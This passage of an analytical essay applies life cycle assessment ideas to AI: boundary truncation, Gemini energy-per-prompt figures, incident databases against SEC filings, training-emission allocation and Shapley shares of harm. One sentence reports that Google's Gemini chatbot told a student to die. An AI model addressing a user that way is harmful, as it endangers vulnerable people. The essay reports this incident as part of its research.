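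The error came from combining wheat and maize in one row. In the invented economy, growing a dollar's worth of wheat releases 5 kilograms of carbon dioxide and a dollar's worth of maize releases 1 kilogram, but the combined row gives 3.3 kilograms for both. Popcorn contains no wheat, so the coarse table greatly overstated its emissions. When Yang and colleagues gave wheat the same direct emissions per kilogram as maize, the hybrid estimate became more accurate than the one with the gap.

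Pomponi and Lenzen (2018), in *Hybrid life cycle assessment (LCA) will likely yield more accurate results*, accept that the popcorn example proves the point in principle, but argue that no real economy looks like it. They compare economies by their dominant eigenvalue, a number calculated from the table *A* that plays roughly the same role as *a* in the simple formula. The closer it is to 1, the more slowly the stages shrink. The popcorn economy has an eigenvalue of 0.12, while most of the real economies they list have eigenvalues between 0.39 (Rwanda) and 0.82 (Italy).

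Pomponi and Lenzen then built a more closely connected version of the popcorn economy, with an eigenvalue of 0.67. An analyst who stopped at the suppliers' suppliers would miss less than 1 per cent of the emissions in the original version and about 41 per cent in the new one. The simple formula gives 30 per cent for the new version because it assumes that emissions shrink at the same rate at every stage. Pomponi and Lenzen also think that combining crops as different as the invented maize and wheat is unusual. When they changed the emissions per dollar from 1 and 5 kilograms to 2 and 4, the error in the coarse table's estimate fell from 64 to 25 per cent.

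Their own example is not much more natural, since its energy supply runs largely on fuel made from maize, the product the analyst leaves out. The arithmetic is also inconsistent. Their accepted manuscript gives a truncation error of 70.8 per cent and a coarse-data error of 70.0 per cent, but the totals printed beside these figures imply 73 and 81 per cent, which would make the coarse data worse. The comparison with real economies is therefore the stronger part of their reply. It shows that truncation errors are probably much larger than the popcorn example suggests, but not that coarse data will always do better.

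Another argument for hybrid assessment is that errors in the tables partly cancel out, while truncation errors do not. Individual entries in the Australian tables could be wrong by 20 to 80 per cent, partly because each averages over different producers and products. But Lenzen found that the final energy figures were typically wrong by only 10 to 20 per cent, because the calculation adds up many entries, and those that are too high offset those that are too low. Truncation always makes the total too low, so adding more products together does not correct it.

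The best choice probably depends on what is missing. Yang and colleagues say that filling a gap may well help if the missing input is electricity, which usually has its own row, but may not help if it is cabbage, which shares a row with very different vegetables. The analyst also has to combine the data carefully. Hagenaars, Heijungs and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid LCA for sustainable transitions*, reviewed 114 hybrid studies and found that many used oversimplified or poorly documented methods to do this.

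Yang and Heijungs went on to ask whether analysts should try to complete the boundary at all. Suppose a government wants to know whether to promote ethanol made from American maize. A complete inventory might include a toy factory on the other side of the world, yet miss the farmers who clear new land because maize has become more expensive, since those farmers supply nothing to the ethanol plant. Yang and Heijungs therefore argue that analysts should spend less time tracing distant suppliers and more time modelling how markets respond. In his reply, *Both completing system boundaries and realistic modeling of the economy*, Schaubroeck (2019) agrees that LCA needs more realistic models of the economy but denies that analysts must stop completing their boundaries to get them. Both sides seem partly right. Predicting how farmers will respond to prices requires a model of the market, but such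 a model won't show whether the analyst has left out part of the supply chain.

### Two figures for one Gemini prompt

AI companies face the same choice when they report how much energy their products use. In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured one product in two ways. The median text prompt in Google's Gemini app in May 2025 used 0.10 watt-hours of electricity by a narrow method and 0.24 watt-hours by a wider one. The wider figure is slightly less than a television uses in nine seconds.

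The narrow method counts only the energy used by the accelerators, the specialised chips that run the model. The wider method adds the ordinary processors and memory that support those chips, idle machines kept ready in case demand rises, and data-centre overhead such as cooling. The accelerators account for 0.14 watt-hours of the wider figure, compared with 0.10 under the narrow method. The two numbers differ because the wider method averages over all of Google's data centres, while the narrow method uses only the most efficient tenth, to imitate laboratory tests in which the chips are always busy.

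| Watt-hours per median prompt | Most efficient tenth of data centres | All data centres |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accelerators | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Processors and memory | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Idle machines | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Overhead | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Total | 0.17 | 0.24 |

The wider boundary therefore multiplies the figure by about 1.7 and the fairer sample by 1.4, which together account for the factor of 2.4. With the sample held constant, counting only the accelerators misses about 42 per cent of the energy. In *How much energy does Google's AI use?*, Vahdat and Dean (2025), two senior Google engineers, call the narrow figure "an optimistic scenario at best".

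Even the wider figure leaves out the networks that carry the prompt to Google, the user's phone or laptop, data storage, and the training of the model. Elsworth and colleagues exclude outside networks and users' devices because Google does not control them. That may be a sensible reason if the aim is to help Google's engineers save energy, but it is unrelated to how much electricity a network or phone uses. The paper leaves training to future work, which would need a rule for dividing the energy used in training among all the prompts a model answers.

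A small share of prompts uses a disproportionate amount of energy. Elsworth and colleagues chose the median so that these prompts would not distort the picture of a typical one, but calculating Google's total consumption from the number of prompts requires the average. The median also covers only text prompts, so it can't be used to estimate the energy needed to produce a video.

The carbon figure also depends on whether the boundary includes credit for the clean electricity Google buys. With that credit, Google reports 0.03 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per prompt. Its accounts for 2024 show 94 grams per kilowatt-hour with the credit and 345 grams without it. Without the credit, electricity alone would account for about 0.08 grams for the median prompt. Google could honestly report either figure, but they measure different things, and a reader who sees only one will not know which it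 measures.

Google's figures had not been independently verified when the company published them, and they are probably out of date. Elsworth and colleagues report that the energy used by the median prompt fell by a factor of 33 in the year to May 2025. The comparison between the two methods will probably stay useful longer than either number, and it helps explain why published figures differ so widely. For one version of Meta's Llama model, two research groups' results differed by a factor of six.

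### Where recorded harms begin

Nobody can meter harms to people, such as a wrong dose, the way Google can meter electricity. The nearest thing to an inventory of these harms is a database of reported incidents. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) combined three public databases into a list of 9,001 incidents since 2016 and compared them with what the companies involved had told investors. In the United States, companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must describe their material risks, meaning those that a reasonable investor would consider important.

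The researchers used language models to sort the incidents and the risks named in company filings into 24 types. On a sample of 100 incidents, the main model's labels closely matched a human coder's. For 1,901 incidents, the researchers had filings from before and after the event from at least one of the companies involved. They excluded seven in which a company had named the risk earlier and then dropped it, leaving 1,894.

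They also recorded where each harm first arose. In 1,107 incidents, it arose in the system's own capabilities, for example because the system gave a wrong answer. In 472, it arose in the way people used or encountered the system, and in 315, in wider systems such as labour markets or the media. The last two groups together make up 787 incidents, or 42 per cent.

The 42 per cent figure could overstate or understate the share of harm that testing models misses. It could be too high because a good test might have revealed some of the 787 incidents. In April 2026, hackers got Meta's support chatbot to link other people's Instagram accounts to new email addresses. Allmendinger and colleagues class the origin of that harm as human interaction, but testers playing the attacker might well have found the weakness. The count could also be too low, because each incident is assigned only one origin.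 A wrong answer that harms the person it concerns counts as a capability failure, so the wrong dose would probably go into that group, and the empty weekend rota would not appear anywhere. The count also gives a death the same weight as a misleading image. It is reasonable evidence that the harms beyond a system's capabilities are not negligible, but it does not measure truncation error.

The division is much sharper in the filings. Companies had named the relevant type of risk, before or after the incident, for 67 per cent of system failures, in which a system made an error, broke down or came under attack. They had done so for only 2 per cent of social system harms (4 of 169 incidents), a group that covers damage to the information people share, disinformation, mass surveillance and the concentration of power.

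In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80 per cent. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had named the type of risk involved in the chatbot incident, but not the type involved in the Turkish one.

Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that companies disclose a harm in their filings once it threatens to cost them money. People can sometimes claim compensation when a company violates their privacy, but hardly anyone can sue over a general decline in the quality of public information. This explanation fits the pattern, although the researchers observed what companies disclosed, not what the incidents cost them. It also fits the trend over time. The share of system failures whose risk type never appeared in the filings fell from 61 per cent in 2016–19 to 19 per cent in 2024–26.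 For social system harms, the share was 99 per cent before 2024 and has been 96 per cent since.

The result depends partly on how finely the researchers divided the risks. When they used 7 broad categories instead of 24 types, the share of social system harms missing from the filings fell from 98 to 58 per cent. Under the broad categories, a company that had warned investors about inaccurate chatbot answers was counted as disclosing damage to the whole information environment, because both count as misinformation. This is the popcorn problem again, since a category that combines unlike things hides gaps. The 24 types are more informative here, but anyone who quotes the 2 per cent figure should mention that it depends on them.

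There are larger limits on what the study can show about general-purpose models:

- The databases rely on press reports, which favour large companies in English-speaking countries and the sorts of harm that journalists notice.
- Of the 9,001 incidents, 6,771 involved no company registered with the SEC. OpenAI was linked to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet, but was not registered and so does not appear in the results.
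- Many of the systems were not general-purpose models. They include Tesla's driver assistance, warehouse robots and search rankings. In 2016–19, every system failure that a company had disclosed involved Tesla.

The study also normally links an incident to whoever provided or deployed the finished system, not to the developer of a model inside it, so it would leave out the developer in the clinic case. Allmendinger and colleagues tested this choice by including the suppliers of such components, which added 53 incidents and left the main percentages almost unchanged. This supports the study's findings about the filings, but 53 incidents are too few to show how often general-purpose models cause harm through other companies' products.

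A company can leave a harm out of a filing without breaking the law. Under securities law, companies must tell investors about risks to their investment, and a small harm to the public may pose no such risk to a very large company. The filings are useful evidence because the law openly draws their boundary around the investor, so harms to other people can fall outside it.

### Who gains from a narrow boundary

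Investors gain from a boundary drawn around their own risks. More generally, Cederlöf and Hornborg argue that drawing the boundary of an environmental assessment is a political act, because it determines whose burdens become visible. They do not think this requires bad faith. An analyst's choice may reflect habit, the available data, or an unexamined view of the world, and still help one group move its burdens out of sight.

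One example is an oil refinery at Lysekil in Sweden, whose owner wanted to expand it. The expansion would have raised its annual emissions from 1.7 to 3.4 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, about 17 per cent of the emissions from Swedish industry. Campaigners objected that this would undermine Sweden's climate target. If the company had built the same refinery just across the border, Sweden's figures would have looked much better, but the atmosphere would have received the same amount of carbon dioxide. The campaigners also drew a convenient boundary, since they concentrated on emissions from the refinery and left out those from the cars and lorries that would burn its fuel.

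In farming, too, the result depends on where the analyst draws the boundary. Industrial farms look very productive when the boundary is the edge of the field, because they grow a lot on each hectare. But according to Cederlöf and Hornborg, the largest emissions in American industrial agriculture come from making nitrogen fertiliser, which happens elsewhere. If the boundary includes the energy used to make fertiliser and other supplies, farms that use few of them can produce more food for the same energy. A fertiliser company and an organic farmer will therefore probably prefer different boundaries.

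These examples show that a boundary can serve somebody's interest, but not that anyone chose it for that reason. Google could have published an energy figure of 0.10 watt-hours, but it published 0.24 and criticised the lower figure, so it wasn't simply trying to report the lowest number. A wide boundary can also serve a company's interest, though. Google's data centres have unusually low overheads, so it should compare well with competitors if everyone has to count them. Its boundary still leaves out whatever Google doesn't control, and the company has put off counting training.

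The argument is most useful as a reason to ask who would look worse if the boundary moved. In the clinic case, the software firm and the clinic would look worse if an assessor who had tested only the model looked beyond it. Either may still have a fair point about cost or evidence. Someone still has to measure the harm outside a boundary, because knowing who benefits from the boundary doesn't show how much harm it leaves out.

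### No input-output table for AI harms

The comparison with life cycle assessment fails most seriously on measurement. Lenzen could estimate what a narrow assessment leaves out because statistical offices publish tables of what industries buy from one another. No such table exists for the harms of AI. The buyer and seller usually both record a sale, but a patient who takes too much medicine may never learn that the chatbot gave the wrong dose. An incident database includes only the cases somebody noticed and reported, so it cannot provide the total an analyst needs to calculate what is missing.

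Even a complete record might not fit the formula. The sum has a limit because the stages of a supply chain get smaller as they are traced back from the dairy. The effects of a general-purpose model spread from one developer to many products and then to many more users, and they may grow at every stage. If they do, *a* is above 1 and the formula gives no answer. Input-output tables do not help here because they cover trade between industries, and Hagenaars and colleagues note that they leave out what happens when consumers use a product and throw it away. That gap may be small for milk, but much of a chatbot's harm to people happens in use. Harms that exist only in the aggregate are even harder to count, because they do not belong to any single stage.

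Hagenaars and colleagues distinguish inputs that the analyst knows about but has no data for from inputs that the analyst does not know exist. For example, an analyst who tests only the clinic's model knows that the clinic has a staff rota, but may not know that patients forward the chatbot's answers to relatives who take the same medicine. The analyst can list the rota as an omission, and perhaps check a few clinics, but cannot list the forwarded answers until somebody discovers them.

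Coarse data can still help an assessor decide where to look. Ward and colleagues recommend using input-output tables to find where the large omissions probably are. Incident databases could do a similar job for AI, as long as assessors don't add their counts to a model's test scores, which measure something different. In the wrong-dose example, a health authority could sample patients admitted to hospital after taking too much medicine and ask how many had consulted a chatbot. This would give a rough size for one omission, although it would miss patients who became ill and stayed at home.

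## How should harm be divided among those who contributed to it?

Even if a health authority could count every wrong dose that followed a chatbot's advice, it would still have to decide how much of the harm to attribute to the developer, the software firm and the clinic. Life cycle assessment has the same allocation problem whenever one process serves several products, as when an oil refinery makes many products from one barrel of crude oil.

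### One refinery, several fuels

A refinery turns crude oil into petrol, diesel, kerosene, lubricating oil and asphalt, and many of them pass through the same equipment. No meter shows how much of the refinery's energy went into the petrol. The analyst therefore picks a measure, such as mass, energy content or market value, and applies a formula:

product's share of the energy = amount of that product ÷ total amount of all products

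In *Allocation of Energy Use in Petroleum Refineries to Petroleum Products*, Wang, Lee and Molburg (2004) divided the energy used by US refineries among their products. Petrol's share was 37.5 per cent by mass, 41.6 per cent by energy content and 57.6 per cent by market value. The share by market value was the highest because petrol cost almost four times as much as heavy fuel oil per unit of energy.

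Those figures come from treating the refinery as a single process. Wang and colleagues also followed the oil through separate steps, such as distillation and cracking, and divided the energy used in each step only among that step's products.

| Measure | Petrol, whole refinery | Petrol, step by step | Diesel, whole refinery | Diesel, step by step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mass | 37.5% | 53.7% | 19.1% | 6.6% |
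| Energy content | 41.6% | 53.3% | 19.9% | 6.7% |
| Market value | 57.6% | 58.7% | 21.2% | 8.2% |

With the finer division, the choice of measure matters much less for petrol, and diesel's share falls by more than 60 per cent whichever measure the analyst uses. The finer division also shows that producing lubricating oil took almost a third of the steam, though the oil made up about 7 per cent of the output by mass.

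Some of the gap between the two methods comes from the data. The whole-refinery figures are based on national output, while the step-by-step figures describe one simplified refinery that made more petrol and much less diesel. For the whole-refinery figures, Wang and colleagues also had to value a mixed group of other products as if it were all heavy fuel oil, which probably overstated petrol's share by market value.

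### The standard's order of preference

The international standard does not leave the choice of rule entirely to the analyst. ISO 14044, the companion to ISO 14040, ranks the options in an order that it took over from an earlier standard, ISO 14041. Ekvall (1999), in *System Expansion and Allocation in Life Cycle Assessment*, explains the order:

1. Avoid dividing the burden, either by splitting the process into steps that each serve one product, or by enlarging the systems under comparison until they all deliver the same things.
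2. If that is impossible, follow the physical relations between products and burdens, meaning how the burden changes when the amount of each product changes.
3. If that is impossible too, use some other relation, such as price.

Ekvall found no case study in which the first option, splitting a process, had removed the problem completely. Enlarging the systems works more often. To compare petrol with ethanol, for example, an analyst could add a separate source of diesel to the ethanol side, so that both sides deliver motor fuel and diesel. But the analyst then has to assume where that diesel would come from, and Ekvall warns that such assumptions are often inaccurate.

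Dividing by mass counts as following a physical relation, the second option, only if the burden depends on mass. An analyst who uses mass because it is easy to measure is using the third option. To follow a physical relation, the analyst asks how much energy the refinery would save if it made less diesel and the same amount of petrol. This question has no answer if the two always come in fixed proportions. Otherwise, the answer can depend on whether the refinery stops making diesel or makes slightly less of it.

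If each contributor's share is calculated from the effect of a slight change in its contribution, the shares also may not add up to the total. Concawe, the European refining industry's research body, notes that emissions figures calculated this way for a refinery's products would not exactly equal the refinery's total emissions, and proposes a way of modelling the refinery so that they do. The choice of method has legal consequences because, according to *Analysis of standard and innovative methods*, the EU has used figures based on slight changes as a reference in its fuel legislation.

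There is a better reason than convenience to divide a refinery's burden among its products by price. People build refineries because they expect to sell the products, so the products that bring in the most money are the main reason the burden exists. Ekvall accepts that this explains why the refinery runs, but it can't be used to predict what would happen if drivers bought less petrol.

The rules therefore give different results partly because they address different questions. For that reason, *Attributional & Consequential Life Cycle Assessment*, a later article by other researchers, argues that the purpose of the study should determine the choice of rule, rather than a fixed order of preference. It adds that any divided process is somewhat artificial. If a plant always makes half a unit of electricity with each unit of heat, dividing emissions by energy content assigns two-thirds of them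 to the heat, even though the plant cannot produce that heat without causing all of them.

### Producers, consumers and the companies between them

Allocation is more contentious among people or countries than among products. National greenhouse gas inventories normally assign emissions to the country where they occur. An alternative rule assigns them to the country that uses the goods. In dry years, when Norway and Sweden have less hydroelectric power, Denmark burns coal to export electricity to them, so Denmark's emissions are higher under the first rule than under the second.

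*Shared producer and consumer responsibility* (Lenzen, Murray and colleagues, 2007) illustrates the dispute with food in a glass jar. It measures the burden as an ecological footprint, in hectares of land. The sand mine causes 8 hectares, the glass maker 0.4, the jar maker 0.2 and the food company 0.2, for a total of 8.8. If each company publishes a full life cycle assessment, it counts its suppliers' footprints as well as its own. The mine then reports 8 hectares, the glass maker 8.4, the jar maker 8.6, and the food company and the consumer 8.8 each. These add up to 42.6, nearly five times the real total.

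Assigning the whole burden to the producers or to the consumer avoids double counting, but it leaves the other with no responsibility. Lenzen and colleagues look for a rule that divides the burden between them. In the simplest version, each company keeps half of the burden it causes or receives and passes the other half to its customer.

| Hectares | Producers pay | Consumer pays | Half kept, half passed on | Share kept depends on value added |
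| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sand mine | 8.0 | 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Glass maker | 0.4 | 0 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Jar maker | 0.2 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.44 |
| Food company | 0.2 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.74 |
| Consumer | 0 | 8.8 | 0.7 | 0.42 |

A company could exploit the half-and-half rule by legally splitting itself in two, which would reduce the burden it passes to its customers. If the food company sells through a reseller that does nothing to the food, the reseller keeps 0.35 hectares and the consumer's share drops from 0.7 to 0.35, although the mine and the jar are the same.

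Lenzen and colleagues close the loophole by linking the share to value added, the difference between what a company sells its product for and what it paid its suppliers:

share that a company keeps = value added ÷ value of its sales

The jar maker sells $8 million worth of jars and adds $4.8 million of that value, so it keeps 60 per cent of the burden. A reseller that adds no value keeps none of the burden. The reasoning is that a company that transforms what it buys usually has more control over how the product is made. Gallego and Lenzen, in *A consistent input-output formulation of shared producer and consumer responsibility*, had earlier shown how to divide a burden among consumers, producers, workers and investors without double counting, but had not settled how large the shares should be.

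The Australian organisations that tried the scheme raised several objections, including that value added depends on scarcity and on what customers will pay, so it is a rough guide to control. A destructive mine that sells its sand cheaply would keep very little of the burden. Lenzen and colleagues reply that their shares reflect influence over the process, not the severity of the damage. I don't find this convincing for the mine, because a mining company usually has a good deal of influence over how it digs.

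Other objections concerned how people would react. One company had already accepted responsibility for all its upstream emissions, and it expected outsiders to be suspicious if a new method suddenly reduced the figure. Sharing responsibility could also weaken campaigns that rely on one group feeling responsible, such as one that asked buyers of Valentine's Day jewellery to think about mine workers. Lenzen and colleagues quote a warning from McKerlie, Knight and Thorpe that a shared approach to waste "does not clearly designate responsibility to any one party". But sharing gives both the seller and the buyer a reason to discuss how to reduce the burden, whereas a rule that assigns it to only one of them leaves the other with little to gain.

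### Who is charged for training a model

The environmental burden of training a model is also shared, because one training run serves every later prompt. The French developer Mistral AI commissioned the consultancy Carbone 4 to carry out a life cycle assessment of its model Large 2, and published figures from it in July 2025. The headline figure was 20.4 kilotonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, but accounts differ on what it covers.

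Mistral AI's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025) describes the figure as the footprint of "training" but says in the same sentence that the model had generated it "after 18 months of usage". MultiLingual's *Mistral Releases First Full Lifecycle Analysis of a Language Model* interprets the figure as covering training alone. ITPro's *Mistral's new sustainability tracker tool shows the impact AI has* reports that, according to the company, it covers both training and use. Carbone 4's *A New Milestone for Environmental Transparency in Generative AI* describes a study that included every phase from hardware manufacture to training and use.

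The figure therefore probably covers both. The 18 months remain puzzling, since Mistral released Large 2 in July 2024 and the figure runs only to January 2025, six months later. Mistral also recommends calculating what share of the total comes from use, but it treats publishing that share as optional and does not give the share for Large 2.

A separate figure gives a rough idea of the split. A 400-token reply from Mistral's assistant adds 1.14 grams, not counting the user's own device, so a billion replies would add 1,140 tonnes, or about 6 per cent of the 20.4 kilotonnes. An outsider can't work out the actual split without knowing how many replies the model gave. Anyone who divides the whole 20.4 kilotonnes among the replies and then adds 1.14 grams to each has probably counted part of the use twice, as the companies in the jar's supply chain did with the sand.

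Suppose, to keep the arithmetic clean, that training a model causes exactly 20,000 tonnes, which is 20 billion grams. If the model answers 10 billion prompts in its lifetime, each prompt's share is

20,000,000,000 g ÷ 10,000,000,000 = 2 g

If the model answers 100 billion prompts, each prompt's share of the training emissions is 0.2 grams. Running the model emits about 1 gram per prompt, so training is either most of a prompt's footprint or a small part of it, depending on how many prompts the model answers.

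A developer dividing a model's training emissions among prompts doesn't know the final number of prompts while customers are still using the model. If it forecasts 100 billion prompts and assigns 0.2 grams to each, but withdraws the model after 10 billion, it has assigned only 2,000 of the 20,000 tonnes. If it instead divides by the prompts answered so far, the first customers appear to cause far more emissions than later ones. Google's figure for a Gemini prompt avoids this problem because it leaves out training.

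Harm from failed experiments is harder to divide. López-Rauhut and colleagues found that debugging and failed runs took almost 14 per cent of the computing for the speech model Moshi, and that design and tuning took 71 per cent. Developing Moshi's main component took around 40 times as much computing as its final training. For the more conventional language model that Moshi was built from, the ratio was about 6.5. An assessment could reasonably attribute all of this to Moshi's users, since the developer would not have had the model without it. But other developers can learn from published research without repeating the failures, so attributing everything to Moshi makes original work look worse than copying. López-Rauhut and colleagues note that Mistral's report does not clearly mention research and development.

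Developers also have to divide the environmental harm from shared servers among the programs that run on them. Ligozat and colleagues suggest dividing the harm from manufacturing a server according to how long each program runs on it, and the harm from its idle power use equally among the programs running at the same time. A program that runs briefly alongside a long-running one would then be assigned half of the idle power used while both run, but a much smaller share of the manufacturing. Both rules are defensible, but a company that could switch between them after seeing the results could easily improve its reported figures.

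### Three careless parties and a harm of 100

The wrong dose differs from a refinery because the developer, the software firm and the clinic each did something that they could have done better. The developer trained a model that gives a dose without asking about kidneys, the firm told it to be brief, and the clinic left the conversations unread at weekends. Suppose that wrong doses cause 100 units of harm a year when all three are careless. All the values here are invented:

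- If only the developer and the firm are careless, the harm is 60.
- If only the developer and the clinic are careless, it is 20.
- For every other combination, including any one party alone, it is 0.

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a rule for dividing a joint result among the people who produced it. Applied to harm, the rule starts with nobody being careless, adds the careless parties one at a time, and records how much the harm rises with each addition. Because these increases depend on the order, each party's share is its average increase over every possible order.

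| Order of adding the careless parties | Developer adds | Firm adds | Clinic adds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer, firm, clinic | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| Developer, clinic, firm | 0 | 80 | 20 |
| Firm, developer, clinic | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| Firm, clinic, developer | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Clinic, developer, firm | 20 | 80 | 0 |
| Clinic, firm, developer | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley share) | 46.7 | 36.7 | 16.7 |

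The shares add up to 100, apart from rounding. The developer has the largest share because no harm occurs without its carelessness, but its share is below 100 because its carelessness causes no harm on its own. Testing a product by adding one part at a time, in a single order, can mislead an assessor because it gives only one row of the table. In the first row, for example, the developer appears to have done no harm.

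Courts often ask the simpler question of whether the harm would have happened but for what the defendant did. If the developer had been careful, all 100 units of harm would have disappeared, so its "but for" share is 100. If only the firm had been careful, 20 units would have remained, so its share is 80. If only the clinic had been careful, 60 would have remained, so its share is 40. These shares add up to 220, more than the total harm of 100, because the effect of changing one thing depends on what else is happening. Concawe's figures fail to add up for a similar reason, and Ekvall's example of a refinery that stops making diesel uses a similar calculation.

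The figures add up to 220 because the same unit of harm can count towards two or three parties, any of whom could have prevented it. Scaling them down to add up to 100 gives 45.5, 36.4 and 18.2, which happen to be close to the Shapley shares in this case. But scaling hides the most useful information in the original figures, that the developer alone could have prevented all the harm.

Shapley's rule also has weaknesses. If the developer bought the software firm, the harm would be divided between two parties instead of three. Their combined share would fall from 83.3 to 80, and the clinic's would rise from 16.7 to 20, although the patients would get exactly the same answers. This resembles the reseller's loophole in the jar's supply chain.

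The rule also needs a value for every combination of parties. Three parties have 8 combinations, counting the one in which nobody is careless, and ten parties have 1,024. An assessor could estimate some values by rerunning test conversations with a better model or different standing instructions. It would be much harder to find out how many patients a weekend nurse would have reached in time.

### Splitting by compute or by revenue

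Training compute and revenue are much easier to look up than the values in Shapley's calculation. But the developer did essentially all the training, so a split by compute gives it the whole 100. The software firm could then write reckless instructions without increasing its share, and the clinic would benefit in the same way.

Harm could be divided according to the revenue each party keeps. Suppose the clinic pays the firm £10,000 a year for the chatbot, the firm passes £2,000 of it to the developer, and patients use the chatbot for free. The firm is then assigned 80% of the harm, the developer 20% and the clinic none. This method favours a developer that sells access cheaply to thousands of firms. A developer that gives its weights away would be assigned no harm at all, however dangerous the model.

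| Rule | Developer | Software firm | Clinic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training compute | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Revenue kept from the chatbot | 20 | 80 | 0 |
| Shapley | 46.7 | 36.7 | 16.7 |
| "But for" | 100 | 80 | 40 |

Under either of the easy rules, the clinic is assigned no share of the harm, although a weekend nurse would have prevented 40 units of it. Using each organisation's total revenue instead would assign almost all of the harm back to the developer, if the developer is a large company. One of the critics of Lenzen and colleagues similarly suggested that shares should depend on financial ability to reduce the damage. Financial ability may be a good basis for deciding who should pay for improvements, but it is a poor measure of who caused the harm.

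Dividing harm by revenue is more defensible than dividing it by compute. The chatbot, like the refinery, exists because somebody expected to earn money from it. A split by compute leaves out the firm's instruction to be brief, which used no training compute but did a great deal of harm.

The parties could also negotiate the division. Ekvall describes a proposal by Rolf Frischknecht, another life cycle researcher, under which companies that control different products of one process agree on a division they all accept as fair. For AI, contracts between developers and their customers could set the division. But a small software firm has little bargaining power against a large developer, and the patient would not take part in the negotiation.

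### Nine planted flaws

The same question arises when people decide what a model can do. In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) tested a very small language model inside a pipeline with several hand-built parts. The model and these parts together found all nine software flaws that the researchers had planted in a test program. Without the hand-built parts, the model found two flaws, or none under a stricter count that required the program to crash.

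Riegler and colleagues conclude that the scaffold was responsible for the result on this test, though someone who read only the first result might conclude that the model was dangerous and should be restricted. Dividing responsibility by training compute would have attributed the whole result to the model, because a scaffold needs no training compute. The researchers point out that the EU's one-third rule for modified models misses scaffold builders for the same reason.

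The comparison between nine flaws and none shows what the model can do alone, but its contribution also depends on how many flaws the rest of the pipeline would have found without it. If the rest would have found none, both were necessary, and Shapley's rule would credit each with 4.5 flaws. If the rest would have found all nine, the model deserves no credit. Riegler and colleagues also traced the flaws to the components that found them. They credited the model with only one, which another part of the pipeline had already found. This makes a small share for the model more likely.

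The experiment was narrow, and Riegler and colleagues state most of its limits themselves. They used one small program written for the purpose, and they had improved the pipeline over several versions against the same nine flaws, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how the pipeline would perform on other software. They did not try a larger model, and they do not claim that systems matter more than models. A frontier model might find many of the flaws without any hand-built parts, and its share of the credit would then be much larger. The result is good evidence that a whole system's score can badly mislead people about the model inside it, but it provides no general figure for dividing the credit.

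### Choices, and blame that need not add up

The emissions from making a jar of food have already occurred by the time it reaches the consumer, but much of a model's harm depends on what people choose to do with it once they have it. Allocation rules don't distinguish between such choices and physical processes. Suppose that a criminal uses a freely available model to carry out an attack that would have been impossible without both the criminal and the developer. Shapley's rule assigns 50 per cent of the harm to each. Few people would say that the criminal was only half to blame, or that the developer was half to blame no matter how much care it had taken.

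Blame has no fixed total to divide among contributors, unlike carbon, of which there is only a limited amount in the air. If two pharmacists each fail to check the same prescription, neither is less careless because the other also failed. Reports from the jar's supply chain that add up to 42.6 hectares instead of 8.8 contain an error, but in the clinic case, "but for" shares that add up to 220 may describe the situation better than any set that adds up to 100.

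Because the total is fixed, adding another party also shrinks each existing party's share. The patient, for instance, contributed to the harm, because it would not have happened if the patient had not asked the question and taken the dose. If the patient joins Shapley's calculation as a fourth contributor, the shares become 31.7 for the developer, 31.7 for the patient, 25 for the firm and 11.7 for the clinic. The patient's share then equals that of the developer, whose model gave the wrong dose. The earlier calculation avoided this by including only parties who had been careless, which was a moral judgement and not a result of the formula. Deciding whom to include is another choice of boundary, and it can matter more than the choice of rule.

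Compensation differs from blame because the patient's losses are a definite sum that somebody has to pay. Where European product liability law has made one company pay the patient in full, a rule such as Shapley's might help determine how much the other company owes it. But dividing a harm doesn't account for carelessness that happened to do no damage. If the clinic across town also left its conversations unread every weekend, but none of its patients with weak kidneys asked about a dose, its share of the harm would be zero under every rule, even though it would have as much reason as the first clinic to change its rota.

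## A share of existing harm, or the change a decision causes?

Suppose the clinic's chatbot gives patients ten wrong doses a year, and the clinic considers switching it off. Its patients might then ask a general chatbot at home the same questions and get twelve wrong doses. An attributional assessment, which assigns existing burdens by a rule, would show an improvement for the clinic, because without a chatbot it would have no share of any wrong dose under any allocation rule. A consequential assessment, which estimates how a decision changes the total, would show two more wrong doses a year. Life cycle analysts disagree about which result a responsible organisation is accountable for.

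### Fish that somebody else would buy

Weidema, Pizzol and colleagues (2018) argue in *Attributional or consequential Life Cycle Assessment* that a responsible decision-maker "must always" answer for what its decisions change, and "may additionally" answer for the rest of its supply chain or value chain. Many companies take responsibility for this chain, which may include activities they cannot influence. Weidema and colleagues think it is inconsistent for a company to accept responsibility for what other firms in the chain do while ignoring the effects of its own decisions.

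This view is very demanding because it counts the consequences of failing to act. A company should look for the most cost-efficient environmental improvement it can make, even if it is unrelated to the company's own products. But the view is lenient about harm that would happen anyway. One of their examples is a food company that buys wild fish caught by bottom trawling, which damages the seabed. If other firms would buy the same fish anyway, the company's purchases change nothing, and taking responsibility for the trawling is optional.

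Brander, Burritt and Christ (2019), in *Coupling attributional and consequential life cycle assessment*, reply that the company has a duty of care for the fish it buys, whether or not its purchases cause the trawling. They accept that anyone choosing between actions needs a consequential assessment, but argue that it is not enough. Consequential results do not add up to the total burden, and they cannot be used to determine which harms a company is responsible for.

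### Four suppliers and two totals

To show why the results do not add up, Brander and colleagues imagine a market with four suppliers of the same product.

| Supplier | Units sold | Emissions per unit (kg) | Total emissions (kg) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10 | 5 | 50 |
| B | 10 | 7.5 | 75 |
| C | 15 | 6 | 90 |
| D | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| All | 45 | | 315 |

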